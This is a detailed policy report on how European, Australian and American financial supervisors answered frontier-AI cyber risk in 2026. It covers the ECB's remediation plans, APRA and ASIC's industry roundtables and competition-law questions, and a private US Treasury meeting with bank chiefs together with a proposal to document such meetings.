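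This document has the least legal force of the three, but it reaches the most firms, including insurers, investment firms and small banks that the ECB did not write to. The ESAs also say that national supervisors may set their own expectations, similar to the ECB's. Some of the ESAs' examples are more specific than the ECB's. For instance, they suggest that firms look into automatic patching for high-risk systems and later extend it to backup and disaster recovery systems. Extending it makes sense because a bank gains little by switching to a backup with the same flaw. Because automatic patching creates risks of its own, the ESAs want firms to decide in advance which patches qualify, test them and be able to undo them.

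### What the ECB asked for

Buch writes that the new models greatly increase the speed and scale of existing risks but do not introduce entirely new ones. As in Britain, the case for relying on existing law depends on the risks not being entirely new.

She first says that banks should deal without delay with the weaknesses that supervisors have already found, whether in inspections, targeted reviews or the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. Banks may find this request the hardest to resist, because they already know about these weaknesses and have had time to fix them, and the ECB does not need to persuade them of anything about AI.

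The plan itself should set out measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines. Buch's annex divides it into six areas:

| Area | Some of the actions that the ECB suggests |
|---|---|
| Exposed systems (short term) | List all technology, including open-source components; reduce what attackers can reach from the internet; fix the outer defences first |
| Patching (short term) | Rank flaws by priority; prepare for more frequent and larger batches of patches; put rapid fixes into contracts with suppliers |
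| Monitoring (short term) | Watch access logs and network traffic for signs of attempted break-ins |
| Governance, funding, training and suppliers (short term) | Check whether budgets and staff are sufficient; find out whether suppliers are ready to patch faster |
| Layered defence and modernisation (structural) | Assume that attackers will get past the outer defences; divide networks into segments; replace unsupported technology |
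| Response and recovery (structural) | Test backups and restoration; rehearse fast, high-volume attacks and the loss of a cloud service; share information with other banks |

Structural measures are more expensive than urgent fixes and take longer. A bank can reorder its patching queue in a few weeks, but replacing the system that holds its customers' accounts may take years. The two also compete for the same engineers. The ECB asks for both in one plan, which makes it harder for a bank to put all its resources into urgent fixes and leave the old systems in place.

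Buch encourages banks to use AI to defend themselves, provided they first assess its benefits and risks and keep it under human oversight. She also suggests they consider whether their appetite for risk still fits the threat, including in their "origination policies", the standards by which they grant loans. She does not explain the connection, but presumably a borrower whose business stops after a cyber attack may be unable to repay.

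She does not say how fast a bank must patch, or even give a rough indication like the one CMORG gave in Britain. Each bank sets its own targets, which respects the differences between banks but makes the plans harder to compare. The six common headings help, but one bank may measure its patching time from the day a flaw becomes public and another from the day its engineers finish testing the patch. The ECB would have to reconcile these measures before it could rank the plans.

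Each plan goes to the bank's Joint Supervisory Team, the ECB and national staff who supervise that bank. The team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. The ECB also compares all the plans (a "horizontal analysis") and shares its conclusions with the banks. Buch did not promise to publish the conclusions, so outsiders may learn little about how good the plans were.

To give banks some relief in return, the ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections and other work case by case. It may also adjust the follow-up to older recommendations that lie outside the six areas but would occupy the same specialists. The relief was sensible because the people who answer a supervisor's questions about technology are often the people who fix it. But the delay also meant that the ECB had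 to start judging the plans without that year's questionnaire answers, which it could have used to check what banks said about themselves.

### Borrowed guidance and the EU's own agencies

Buch's second annex lists thirteen pieces of guidance, and only two come from EU bodies. Five are British: three posts by the NCSC, the joint statement of 15 May and CMORG's guidance for firms. Cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada and Singapore wrote one each, and another is a joint statement by the Five Eyes agencies. The last two are advisories from FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats.

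The foreign agencies have no authority over a bank in Milan or Frankfurt. But common software has the same flaws everywhere, and a bank that operates in several countries benefits if its supervisors all refer it to the same advice. Despite the disclaimer in its footnote, the British statement is now a reference for plans that euro area supervisors will assess.

The EU has its own cyber security agency, ENISA, which advises governments and companies and supports cooperation between member states. Another EU body, CERT-EU, responds to attacks on the EU's institutions. Neither can give orders to a bank. The ENISA document in the annex is a draft playbook on secure software design from March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. By 31 July, however, the ESAs could point to ENISA recommendations on frontier AI. For current threat intelligence, Buch refers banks to the computer emergency response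 teams responsible for them. The ECB signed its letter alone and told banks where to find technical advice, whereas in Britain the NCSC helped to develop the industry's guidance.

The European Commission published an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI on 7 July. It is a policy programme, separate from the plans that banks had to write. According to Linklaters, the Commission and ENISA are to produce a blueprint by the end of 2026 on how AI developers can give European organisations access to advanced models for defence. The blueprint would be guidance, so developers could decline to follow it.

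The ECB wanted plans for AI-enabled defence by the end of October, but the blueprint might not appear until two months later. The European Banking Authority (EBA), one of the three ESAs, found that some financial institutions already use frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

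### If several countries' banks fail at once

Even if every bank had a good plan, someone would still have to coordinate the response when an attack crosses borders. The EU has a framework for this, the pan-European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework (EU-SCICF). It grew out of a December 2021 ESRB recommendation that the ESAs develop a coordinated response with the ECB, the ESRB and national authorities. In July 2024 the ESAs announced that the framework would have a secretariat, a forum for testing the arrangements and a crisis coordination function.

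If attackers used the same flaw against banks in Spain, Austria and Finland on the same morning, each national authority would see trouble at its own banks and might take it for a local problem. Through EU-SCICF, the authorities can establish that it is one attack and agree on what to tell the public. They can also warn one another before they act. For example, if the Spanish authorities wanted banks to disconnect from a payment system, banks elsewhere would need to know that expected payments would not arrive.

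EU-SCICF helps authorities coordinate, but they still act under their own powers. It also connects only some of the people a response would need. In its warning, the ESRB calls EU-SCICF a valuable platform for financial authorities but says an effective response must also involve AI developers, software companies, security firms and open-source maintainers. Even if the authorities agree on what to do, they could still lack a patch if the company that makes the faulty software isn't involved.

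### After 31 October

Nine days after the deadline, Buch reported to the Eurogroup, the euro area's finance ministers. In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), she wrote that the ECB was assessing the plans to identify areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry. She gave no verdict on the plans at that stage.

The ECB published its yearly assessment of each bank's risks on 19 November. It found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). These figures support the demand for plans, but they also raise doubt about the method, since most banks still had weaknesses in the area DORA governs almost two years after it began to apply. The figures can't show whether the plans are working, because the banks had only just submitted them.

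Buch said on the same day that the ECB follows up more intensely on more serious deficiencies. Reuters' *EZB* (2026) reports that the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks in 2026. Such measures require a bank to change how it works, not to hold more capital. There were about half as many new measures as the year before, but they cover everything from lending to governance, so the fall doesn't show that the ECB has become more lenient about cyber security.

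Under its priorities for 2027 to 2029, also published that day, supervisors will assess how banks are responding to AI-based cyber threats and will carry out on-site inspections on cyber security and suppliers, according to ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026). An inspector who has a bank's plan can check whether the bank has replaced the old server as it reported.

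Some of the ECB's own findings could cast doubt on its emphasis on attacks. Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks from the start of 2025 to September 2026, and about a fifth of incidents began at outside suppliers, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks*. The ECB can answer that it also asked banks to plan for supplier failures, and that past incidents are a poor guide if attackers are only now getting better tools. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, has said that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term, because financial institutions may face higher costs and tighter constraints when using it for defence (AWP's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI*).

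The ECB seems satisfied enough with this kind of request to use it again. Citing the Financial Times, myportal.gr's *ΕΚΤ* reports that in December the ECB was preparing a letter asking the largest banks to upgrade their encryption faster and report on their progress. Buch had announced a letter on this subject in July. The upgrade is meant to protect data against future quantum computers. In an EBA survey of 85 banks, only 8% had an operational roadmap for it.

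There is less to report from national supervisors. A&O Shearman expected BaFin and its counterparts to make similar demands of smaller banks. The Italian article *BCE chiede alle banche difese contro l’IA entro il 31 ottobre* reports that the Bank of Italy and the insurance supervisor IVASS have asked firms to assess what advanced AI means for their cyber security. The article may be unreliable, because it also lists human confirmation of sensitive transactions among the ECB's demands, which does not appear in the ECB's letter. Capital's *Companiile AI ar putea intra sub supravegherea financiară a UE* reports that, at a meeting in Paris in early December, French and Irish central bank officials discussed banks' dependence on technology suppliers and whether AI developers might come under EU oversight.

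### The burden on smaller firms

Much of the work in such a plan is nearly as great for a small bank as for a large one. Every bank needs a list of its software and a way to approve an emergency patch at night. The ESRB names fixed costs, tight resources and limited access to specialists as reasons why some institutions will cope badly. If national supervisors copied the ECB's letter, a small savings bank might well have to take someone off patching to write the plan.

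Even large banks have to make trade-offs to defend themselves. ING's chief technology officer, Daniele Tonella, says that defensive work such as separating systems may delay new features, according to PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). ING also shuts systems down at the first sign of trouble, because it considers an intrusion worse than a few hours without a service. A small bank may have nobody on duty at night to make that decision.

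The ESAs answer that a "one-size-fits-all approach" would be neither proportionate nor efficient. They are repeating a principle already in DORA, which requires firms to apply its rules according to their size, risk profile and the complexity of what they do, and gives some small firms a simplified set of duties. In the ESAs' annex, a firm might start with basic multi-factor authentication and give employees only the access they need. As its controls mature, it could add software that detects unusual behaviour and permissions that expire when a task is done.

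Proportionality works well for the small firm's own customers. It is less satisfactory for the system, because it allows the weakest firms to do the least, and the ESRB warns that the weakest link may affect everyone's stability. The ESAs appear to have noticed the problem. When they restate DORA's list of things to consider, they add "interconnectedness". A small company that processes payments for fifty banks could not then use its size as a reason to do less.

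Many small banks also share their technology. Most of Germany's savings banks, for example, use the same IT company, Finanz Informatik. Several hundred separate plans for patching the same systems would waste effort. A supervisor would learn more from one thorough plan by the provider and a short plan from each bank covering what it controls itself. But the banks could not leave everything to the provider. Buch reminds the large banks that they remain "fully accountable" for the risks of outsourced services, and the same is true of small banks under DORA.

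## The Australian case for industry roundtables with other agencies present

Australia's regulators brought competing firms and their suppliers together, whereas the ECB dealt with its banks one at a time and each bank wrote a plan for its own supervisors. In June and July 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) held nine roundtables on frontier AI with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). APRA supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and most pension funds, while ASIC licenses financial firms and oversees markets. The country's cyber security agency, central bank, Treasury and competition authority also took part. APRA and ASIC had already written to firms about what they expected.

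### APRA's review and its letter of 30 April

APRA wrote to every firm it regulates 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, but most of the letter was based on earlier work. In late 2025 its staff had examined how a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees (who run Australia's workplace pension funds) used AI and managed the risks. APRA (2026) did not give the number of firms in the letter, but Therese McCarthy Hockey, who signed it, said in a June speech published by APRA that there were 11. She called them representative, though APRA described them in the letter as a sample of the largest. APRA published its findings partly to help firms that had done less with AI.

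All the firms were adopting AI, and many were trying it in work such as processing loan applications and sorting insurance claims. APRA found that their controls had fallen behind. Many directors were keen on the benefits but knew too little to challenge management, and boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. Firms had not adapted their access controls to AI agents. Programmers using AI tools were writing code so fast that it strained the checks on new software. Some employees used AI outside approved controls, and firms often had a policy about this but no technical means of stopping it.

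Some firms relied on one AI provider for several purposes, and few had tested how they would replace it. Their contracts rarely gave them specific rights to audit the provider or to be told about changes to the model. Many firms also checked their AI systems only at intervals or by sampling, which works badly when a model's performance can deteriorate between checks.

APRA did not publish counts. Among 11 firms, "few" might mean one or four, so nobody can use the letter to measure later progress.

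Like the British authorities, APRA relied on rules it already had. In a press release on the same day, APRA (2026) said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". The letter names no particular rule, but in June McCarthy Hockey named two of APRA's binding prudential standards, CPS 234 on information security and CPS 230 on operational risk. The law firm Corrs explains both in *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*. Under CPS 234, a firm's security must be commensurate with the threats it faces, so firms have to do more as attackers improve. CPS 230 requires firms to set limits on the disruption of critical operations, manage their important suppliers and test how they would stop using them.

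APRA warned in a letter that it would take stronger supervisory action against firms that managed AI risks badly and, where appropriate, pursue enforcement. In *APRA's AI letter*, Clayton Utz lawyers Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) called the letter APRA's first published set of AI-specific expectations for boards and executives.

### ASIC's letter of 8 May

Eight days later, ASIC wrote to all its licensees and market participants. APRA does not supervise many of these firms, such as financial advisers, so CPS 230 and CPS 234 do not apply to them. For them, ASIC relies on the general duties that come with a licence. It had recently won a case on those duties against FIIG Securities. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as a $2.5 million enforcement outcome for cyber security failures. ASIC concluded from the judgment that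 a firm must manage cyber risk in a way that is demonstrably effective and proportionate to its size and complexity.

ASIC (2026) encouraged firms to take twelve steps. Most are familiar, such as protecting their most important systems, patching promptly, rehearsing their response to an attack and watching their suppliers. Another is to consider the cumulative effect of related weaknesses, because an attacker using frontier AI may be able to combine several minor ones into a serious break-in. A bank that ranks each weakness separately could give them all low priority.

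Simone Constant, the commissioner who signed the letter, wrote that these were "not new expectations" and that firms should not wait for perfect clarity about the new models. She also asked them to "please ensure" that their boards and risk committees discussed the letter. In its press release, ASIC wrote that firms "are required" to do this, but cited no rule. Corrs follows the press release and treats the discussion as a documented obligation. A sensible board would have put the letter on its agenda anyway, since this takes little effort and the minutes would later show that the directors knew of the threat.

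### Nine roundtables

Regulators can tell firms what they expect by letter, but firms can't learn from each other that way. APRA had held a roundtable in July 2025, after cyber attacks on superannuation funds that April. According to APRA's published notes, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Michelle McGuinness, told attendees that successful attackers often repeat their methods across a sector. If so, other funds benefit greatly from hearing quickly from the first one attacked.

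The 2026 roundtables were much larger. In *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), APRA and ASIC report more than 380 entities and 600 attendees. Banks, payment companies and mortgage brokers attended, as did trade associations with more than 70,000 members between them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, supported the meetings. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the Treasury and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) participated.

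Roundtables help small firms most. McCarthy Hockey expected the largest companies to get early access to the best models and use them to search their own systems for flaws. A small insurer may have neither the access nor the specialists, but it can learn from a large bank which kinds of flaw the models find and which warnings are false alarms. The bank benefits too, because an attacker who breaks into a small partner may use the connection between them to get into the bank. After the roundtables, some of the more advanced firms arranged practical workshops for others.

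Regulators can also invite suppliers they do not regulate to a roundtable. CPS 230 requires a bank to manage its suppliers, but the suppliers do not answer to APRA, and 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore, according to *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026). If one bank asks its software company for faster patches, the company may treat this as one customer's demand and offer to discuss the price. The request is harder to dismiss when dozens of customers make it in front of two regulators. Still, the regulators cannot make the company change anything, and a supplier that expects criticism can stay away.

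Firms also gain from hearing the ASD directly, because a supervisor who passes on its warning may not be able to answer technical questions about it. At a roundtable, a bank's engineer can ask the ASD whether cutting a server off from the internet is enough until a patch is ready. APRA's supervisor hears the answer too, so the two agencies are less likely to give the bank conflicting advice. The ASD can also learn which of its recommendations small firms cannot carry out. APRA and ASIC do not describe what the ASD told participants, so these advantages are plausible but undocumented.

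The size of the meetings, which averaged about 67 people, limited all of this. If a meeting lasted two hours and everyone spoke, each person would have had less than two minutes. A bank would also be foolish to describe an unfixed flaw in front of so many competitors and suppliers. Meetings like these are better for sharing general lessons than detailed warnings.

### Why the competition authority was there

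At the 2025 roundtable, McGuinness also spoke of a tension between competition and collaboration that can hold back collective progress on cyber security. One reason for this tension is that competition law restricts how rival banks exchange commercially sensitive information and coordinate their dealings with suppliers, even when they mean to improve security. For example, if several banks agreed to drop a software company unless it promised patches within a day, their customers might be safer, but the banks would be using their combined buying power against a supplier.

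The ACCC can authorise conduct that might otherwise break competition law. In their joint paper, APRA and ASIC advise firms that want to share commercially sensitive information, or coordinate in other risky ways, to apply for an authorisation. Corrs mentions other options, such as strict protocols for what firms may share or carefully structured joint ventures, but says firms need detailed legal advice first.

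The superannuation funds and their trade body, ASFA, for example, wanted a shared platform, SuperFCX, where funds could exchange information about threats, and the funds wanted to choose its provider together. ASFA's *The Superannuation Cyber and Financial Crime Coordination Framework* explains that competing funds need ACCC authorisation to buy such a service jointly. ASFA applied in March 2026. At least ten weeks later, on 11 June, the ACCC gave interim authorisation, which let funds take preparatory steps to join. It published a draft decision on 24 July, and the funds expected the final one in September or October. The roundtables ended before the ACCC had reached a final decision.

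In return, ASFA accepted that participants would not share prices, profit margins, commercial strategy or investment information, according to iTnews' *Super funds seek to coordinate sector's cyber threat response*. These restrictions should hinder the funds little, because they can warn each other about a stolen password or a hostile internet address without revealing their fees.

The ACCC can also move faster. Australia's banks applied on 10 July 2023 for urgent permission to discuss a common standard against scams, and had interim permission by 3 August, as Penny (2023) reported in *Banks given green light to join forces on anti-scam industry standards*. Even three weeks is too long once an attack has begun, so firms need permission in advance for the information they expect to share in an emergency.

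Having officials present does not remove firms' need for permission to cooperate. The ACCC's *AusPayNet authorised to collaborate about the future of account-to-account payment infrastructure* reports that the commission allowed payment companies to hold discussions that would include the Reserve Bank and Treasury, but not to carry out whatever they agreed. They might need to apply again for that. By the same reasoning, a bank could not assume that a plan was lawful because it was first raised at a roundtable the ACCC attended. The ACCC's attendance was still useful, since firms could find out early which ideas would need an application and the ACCC could hear why they wanted to cooperate.

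ASFA applied to the ACCC before Anthropic announced Mythos, and it traces the project to the attacks of April 2025. Capital Brief's *Super funds seek ACCC approval to team up on cyber risks* links the application to fears about the model, and those fears may have made it more urgent. The funds also had to settle who would run their joint work, which ACCC permission cannot decide. Investment Magazine's *Industry tensions over who will lead on cyber governance standards* (2026) reported disagreement about this in July.

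### From discussion to expectation

APRA and ASIC published their joint paper on 27 August. Much of it reports what participants told them. Firms said that weak basic controls had become more damaging, that boards needed to make important decisions before a crisis, and that a failure at a shared supplier could spread through the sector.

But the paper opens under a heading about the regulators' own expectations, and it is often hard to tell whose view a sentence gives. The regulators first report the participants' main message, that the industry must move from awareness to action. They then write that boards now face the question of whether their firms can "make decisions, maintain critical operations and recover" when incidents unfold faster. Corrs quotes this passage as an explicit statement by the regulators and describes the whole paper as a single statement of their expectations.

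The regulators end their paper with a table of questions for boards and the evidence that would show a firm is prepared. They call it "preparedness topics from roundtables" and say it contains examples of questions that participants thought boards should ask, but APRA (2026) called it a preparedness checklist in the press release. Lawyers have advised clients accordingly. Mondaq's *Frontier AI* recommends that firms document their decisions, tests and repairs as they go, so that they have evidence to show.

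There is a good case for setting expectations this way, because firms that have just discussed a problem with their regulators can point out advice that will not work. The paper contains some evidence that they did. In June, McCarthy Hockey said that nothing would find and patch flaws faster than AI and urged firms to "fight fire with fire". By August, the regulators were reporting that firms saw promise in defensive AI but had little that they could govern, measure and use on a large scale. Participants also consistently said that it was no substitute for basic controls, a point McCarthy Hockey had made herself.

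A roundtable is still not the same as formally consulting on a draft text. The regulators published no estimate of the checklist's cost, and firms that did not attend will probably face the same questions from their supervisors.

### One row of the checklist at a mid-sized bank

The table has four rows, on decision-making, basic cyber security, critical dependencies and collective resilience. In the row on dependencies, a board asks which providers support the bank's critical operations and what would happen if a common provider failed. The evidence is dependency maps, concentration assessments, tested fallback arrangements, and clear accountability between the bank and its providers.

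This example uses an invented bank and invented figures. The bank has 400,000 customers and has decided under CPS 230 that it can tolerate at most four hours without outgoing payments.

The bank's staff start by mapping the services that each payment depends on. Every payment goes through an account system that the bank rents from a software company, then through a fraud check from a second company. The bank has a contract with a third company for a standby fraud check. When the staff ask where each service runs, they learn that all three companies use the same cloud provider's data centres in Sydney. A list of suppliers would not show this. If those data centres fail, the bank loses its account system and both fraud checks.

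The bank then tests its fallback on a Sunday night. It disconnects the cloud services and tries to send payments from a backup copy of the account system in its own building. This takes seven hours, three more than the bank can tolerate. Engineers spend two of those hours looking for someone with authority to release payments without a fraud check. The board can deal with this before any real attack, for example by allowing the head of payments to release wages and small transfers unchecked for one day. This would save two hours, but the bank would still be an hour over its limit and would have to speed up the technical work.

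Accountability comes next. The bank's contract obliges the software company to make reasonable efforts to restore the service, but sets no deadline. The bank asks for a three-hour limit. The company replies that eight other banks use the same system and that it would restore service one bank at a time.

The bank cannot solve this problem alone, because every bank wants to be first. At a roundtable, the company, its customers and the Reserve Bank could discuss which payments matter most to the country. If the nine banks wanted to negotiate new contract terms together, they would need legal advice and perhaps the ACCC's authorisation.

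A supervisor could then ask the bank for the map, the result of the Sunday test and the board's decision.

### What the regulators did not measure

APRA and ASIC did not measure how ready the 380 entities were. Their joint paper doesn't give the number that had tested their backups or how long they took to install an urgent patch. The regulators report that discussions "unanimously" reinforced the importance of basic controls, but few firms would tell their regulator otherwise.

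Firms also had reasons to be careful about what they admitted. A bank that admitted to running old, unpatched servers would have done so in front of competitors, suppliers and the authorities that can take action against it. The regulators then chose which comments to publish. Most of the themes, including patching, the role of boards and dependence on suppliers, had already appeared in the April and May letters. The firms may have agreed with the regulators or repeated what the regulators had just told them.

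These are good reasons not to use the paper as evidence that the sector is prepared, but weaker reasons not to hold roundtables, which APRA and ASIC set up to spread knowledge quickly. The alternative is a closer examination like APRA's own review, but that covered 11 firms, and APRA published the findings months later. The roundtables reached more than 380 entities in two months. If the regulators had graded the answers, firms would probably have said less about their difficulties, and small firms would have learned less.

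APRA has other ways to check how prepared firms are. Its corporate plan, published in August, includes work on AI governance and reviews under CPS 230, according to Cueto (2026), in *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk*. In 2027 APRA will model disruption caused by AI in a stress test for the first time. Its chair, John Lonsdale, said in November that large institutions were not yet adequately prepared, according to UA.News' *Australia’s APRA to conduct AI risk stress tests*, which relays a report by ABC News Australia. He evidently did not take firms' willingness at the roundtables as proof that they were ready.

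The regulators could have collected some figures without making the discussions less open. They could have asked each firm to report anonymously how many days its last urgent patch took and when it last restored a critical system from backup. The answers would have been rough, but a small insurer could have compared itself with others of its size, and APRA and ASIC could have asked the same questions a year later.

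## The American case for private briefings and examiner questions

American officials have mostly kept their conversations with banks small, whereas at the Australian roundtables a bank could only describe its weaknesses in front of dozens of people, including competitors. On 7 April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of a few large banks in person. By October three federal supervisors were asking individual banks how they used and controlled AI. The officials published no account of the meeting or the questions, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

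### The meeting at the Treasury

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) described how the meeting came about three days after it took place. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo to the Treasury's headquarters in Washington at short notice. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend, but his bank probably needed the warning least because it already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Many of the executives were already in town for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest lenders. This helps explain how Bessent and Powell could gather them on the day of Anthropic's announcement.

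According to Bloomberg's sources, Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of the sources said Powell's presence made the banks more likely to believe that the concern was about the financial system. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court, so the banks might have taken a warning about an Anthropic product from Bessent alone as part of that dispute.

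Bloomberg names none of these sources. The Federal Reserve and the banks declined to comment, and the Treasury did not immediately respond. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, is the only official on the record. When Fox News asked him about the meeting on 10 April, he spoke of "a sense of urgency" and did not dispute that it had happened. In his quoted answer, he does not say who was there or what Bessent and Powell told them.

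Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement had presented the restriction as the company's own plan. Both accounts can be true if the company made the decision and officials welcomed it, but they don't show how much say the government had.

### The case for a closed room

Almost all the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so an official could not publicly tell banks which of their systems were most exposed without also telling attackers. In a private meeting, an official could name the software, answer questions about it, and admit which parts of the warning were unverified. Nobody has reported that Bessent and Powell went into such detail.

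A private warning can also reach the chief executive faster. A letter about cyber security may pass through the compliance and technology departments before the chief executive reads a summary. A chief executive who hears the warning directly can move engineers off a product launch that afternoon, or let them take a service offline to install an urgent patch. Chief executives will also find it hard to treat the matter as routine when the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve have called them in.

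Secrecy may also prevent alarm, though in this case the secrecy lasted only three days. The public then learned that officials had urgently summoned the heads of several of the country's largest banks, but not what the officials had told them. This could worry depositors more than a dull joint statement would have.

Examiners' questions let supervisors learn before they tell banks what to do. In April nobody had much experience of controlling AI agents inside a bank, so supervisors would have had to guess which controls worked if they had written detailed requirements then. Examiners who ask thirty banks the same questions can compare the answers, as the ECB does with its banks' plans, and check them against the banks' own records. A bank can also tell its examiner about a failed test without its competitors finding out, though the examiner can still take action against the bank.

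American supervisors have also addressed the risk publicly. On 7 May, a month after the meeting, the OCC warned in its *Semiannual Risk Perspective* that AI was making attacks on banks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and was letting less skilled people attempt them. It added that banks could use AI to defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026).

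### The Treasury as lead agency

Bessent had a formal reason to call the meeting. The American government assigns each critical sector a lead agency for security, called its sector risk management agency, and the Treasury is the one for financial services. The Treasury assesses threats to the sector, passes on information and helps coordinate the response to serious incidents. It works with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the same work across all sectors.

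The role gives the Treasury little power over a particular bank. The OCC is a bureau of the Treasury but makes its own supervisory decisions, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) are independent agencies. But the Treasury chairs a standing committee of financial regulators on threats to the sector's infrastructure. Bessent could therefore have sent a warning through existing channels, as the Bank of Canada did, but reaching five chief executives that way would have taken longer than inviting them to a meeting.

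In March 2024 the Treasury had also published a report on AI and cyber security in financial services, which President Biden had ordered the previous October. Its staff interviewed 42 companies and other organisations, including banks of various sizes and technology suppliers. The report already listed finding vulnerabilities among the ways attackers might use AI, but gave more attention to fraud. Large banks had far more data than small ones for training fraud-detection systems, and the Treasury wanted firms to share more of it. The Treasury also found that banks, suppliers and regulators used the same AI terms to mean different things, and proposed a common vocabulary.

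In February 2026 the Treasury released that vocabulary, together with a voluntary framework that adapts the National Institute of Standards and Technology's general AI risk management framework for financial firms. Both came out less than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. They can help a bank decide who should approve a new AI system and how to test it, but they were not meant to help its chief executive decide what to do, in the week of the announcement, about thousands of unpatched flaws in other companies' software.

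### Shah's objection to a warning without a record

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, accepts that officials may need to warn banks in private. But in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, he objects that they kept no written record. He can't know whether anyone took notes, but no official account has come out. The chief executives left with an important warning but, he writes, no indication of what they had to do about it. If one of their banks later suffers a serious attack, a court may have to work out what its chief executive heard on 7 April. Shah thinks this could matter under three areas of law.

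He begins with directors' duty to oversee the company. Under *Caremark*, a line of Delaware cases, directors must try in good faith to have a system that alerts them to major risks, and must respond when it does. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder of an ice-cream maker sue its directors after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have had no system for monitoring food safety. No court has decided whether a personal warning from the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair is a red flag that directors must respond to. If it is, a chief executive who kept the warning from the board could expose the bank's directors to a lawsuit, and they would have no official record showing what it required.

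Such lawsuits rarely succeed, because shareholders have to show bad faith. Anthropic published the main facts on the day of the meeting, and the press reported the meeting within the week, so a bank's directors could hardly claim they hadn't heard about Mythos, even if their chief executive didn't tell them. The meeting adds to their legal exposure mainly if Bessent and Powell said more than Anthropic had published, and outsiders can't know whether they did without a record of the meeting.

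Shah's next argument is about disclosure to investors. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies to describe their material cyber risks and how their boards oversee them. After the meeting, a bank's lawyers had to consider whether its description was still adequate, but they had only the chief executive's memory to rely on. If attackers later broke in and investors sued, the bank would find it harder to show that it had weighed the warning carefully. It could reduce this problem by writing down the chief executive's recollections the same day, although a court might give less weight to the bank's own note than to one that officials had written.

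The third argument is weaker for banks. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair practices, and in *FTC v. Wyndham*, a case about a hotel group whose systems hackers had repeatedly broken into, a federal appeals court accepted that careless cyber security can be an unfair practice. Shah argues that a bank that has heard a warning from the highest level has less excuse for poor security. But the act exempts banks from the commission's jurisdiction, so the banking agencies enforce the prohibition against them. Those agencies would know, or could ask, what the Federal Reserve's chair had told the banks. The argument applies better to the energy and health companies that Shah would also like officials to warn.

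### His four-part procedure

Shah wants the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and CISA to issue joint guidance on such meetings.

The guidance would first explain what justifies a meeting. There should be a credible technical assessment that a model is much better than its predecessors at finding or exploiting flaws, and evidence that it has done so in software that supervised firms use. The agencies should also have concluded that their ordinary channels are inadequate. They could still call a meeting in other circumstances, or decide against one even if all these conditions were met.

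The guidance would then determine who attends. Shah wants the most senior executive of each systemically important bank to attend in person, along with their counterparts at other financial firms that the government has designated as systemically important and at major energy and health organisations. Afterwards, the agencies would send attendees a confidential written summary by a set deadline. Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, document what it decided to do, and consider the warning in its regular cyber risk assessments.

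None of this had to delay the April meeting much, because most of the work comes afterwards. Shah also cites precedents in which agencies eventually replaced informal arrangements with written ones, including the banking agencies' 2021 rule on reporting cyber incidents and the directives to pipeline operators after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

He chose guidance because agencies can issue it without the long consultation that a rule needs. He also says his proposal would not change any firm's obligations. This is hard to reconcile with requiring chief executives to attend and boards to document their response, since American guidance lacks the force of law. Banks would probably comply anyway to stay on good terms with their supervisors, but a hospital group has no bank supervisor and could decline.

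Keeping the summary confidential raises a similar problem. Shah relies on the bank examination privilege, which often allows supervisors to keep their communications with banks out of court. The privilege is not absolute, and it's hard to see how it would protect a summary in a power company's files.

Shah recognises that agencies have reasons to leave no record. Opponents in a lawsuit may obtain a record, firms may treat it as a precedent, and officials may find it harder to change their minds. In April the officials had a further reason for caution because they could not yet verify much of what Anthropic had told them. Shah answers that the agencies had already given up some of their freedom by calling the meeting. The banks' lawyers will interpret the warning whether or not there is a document, and without one the agencies can't correct them.

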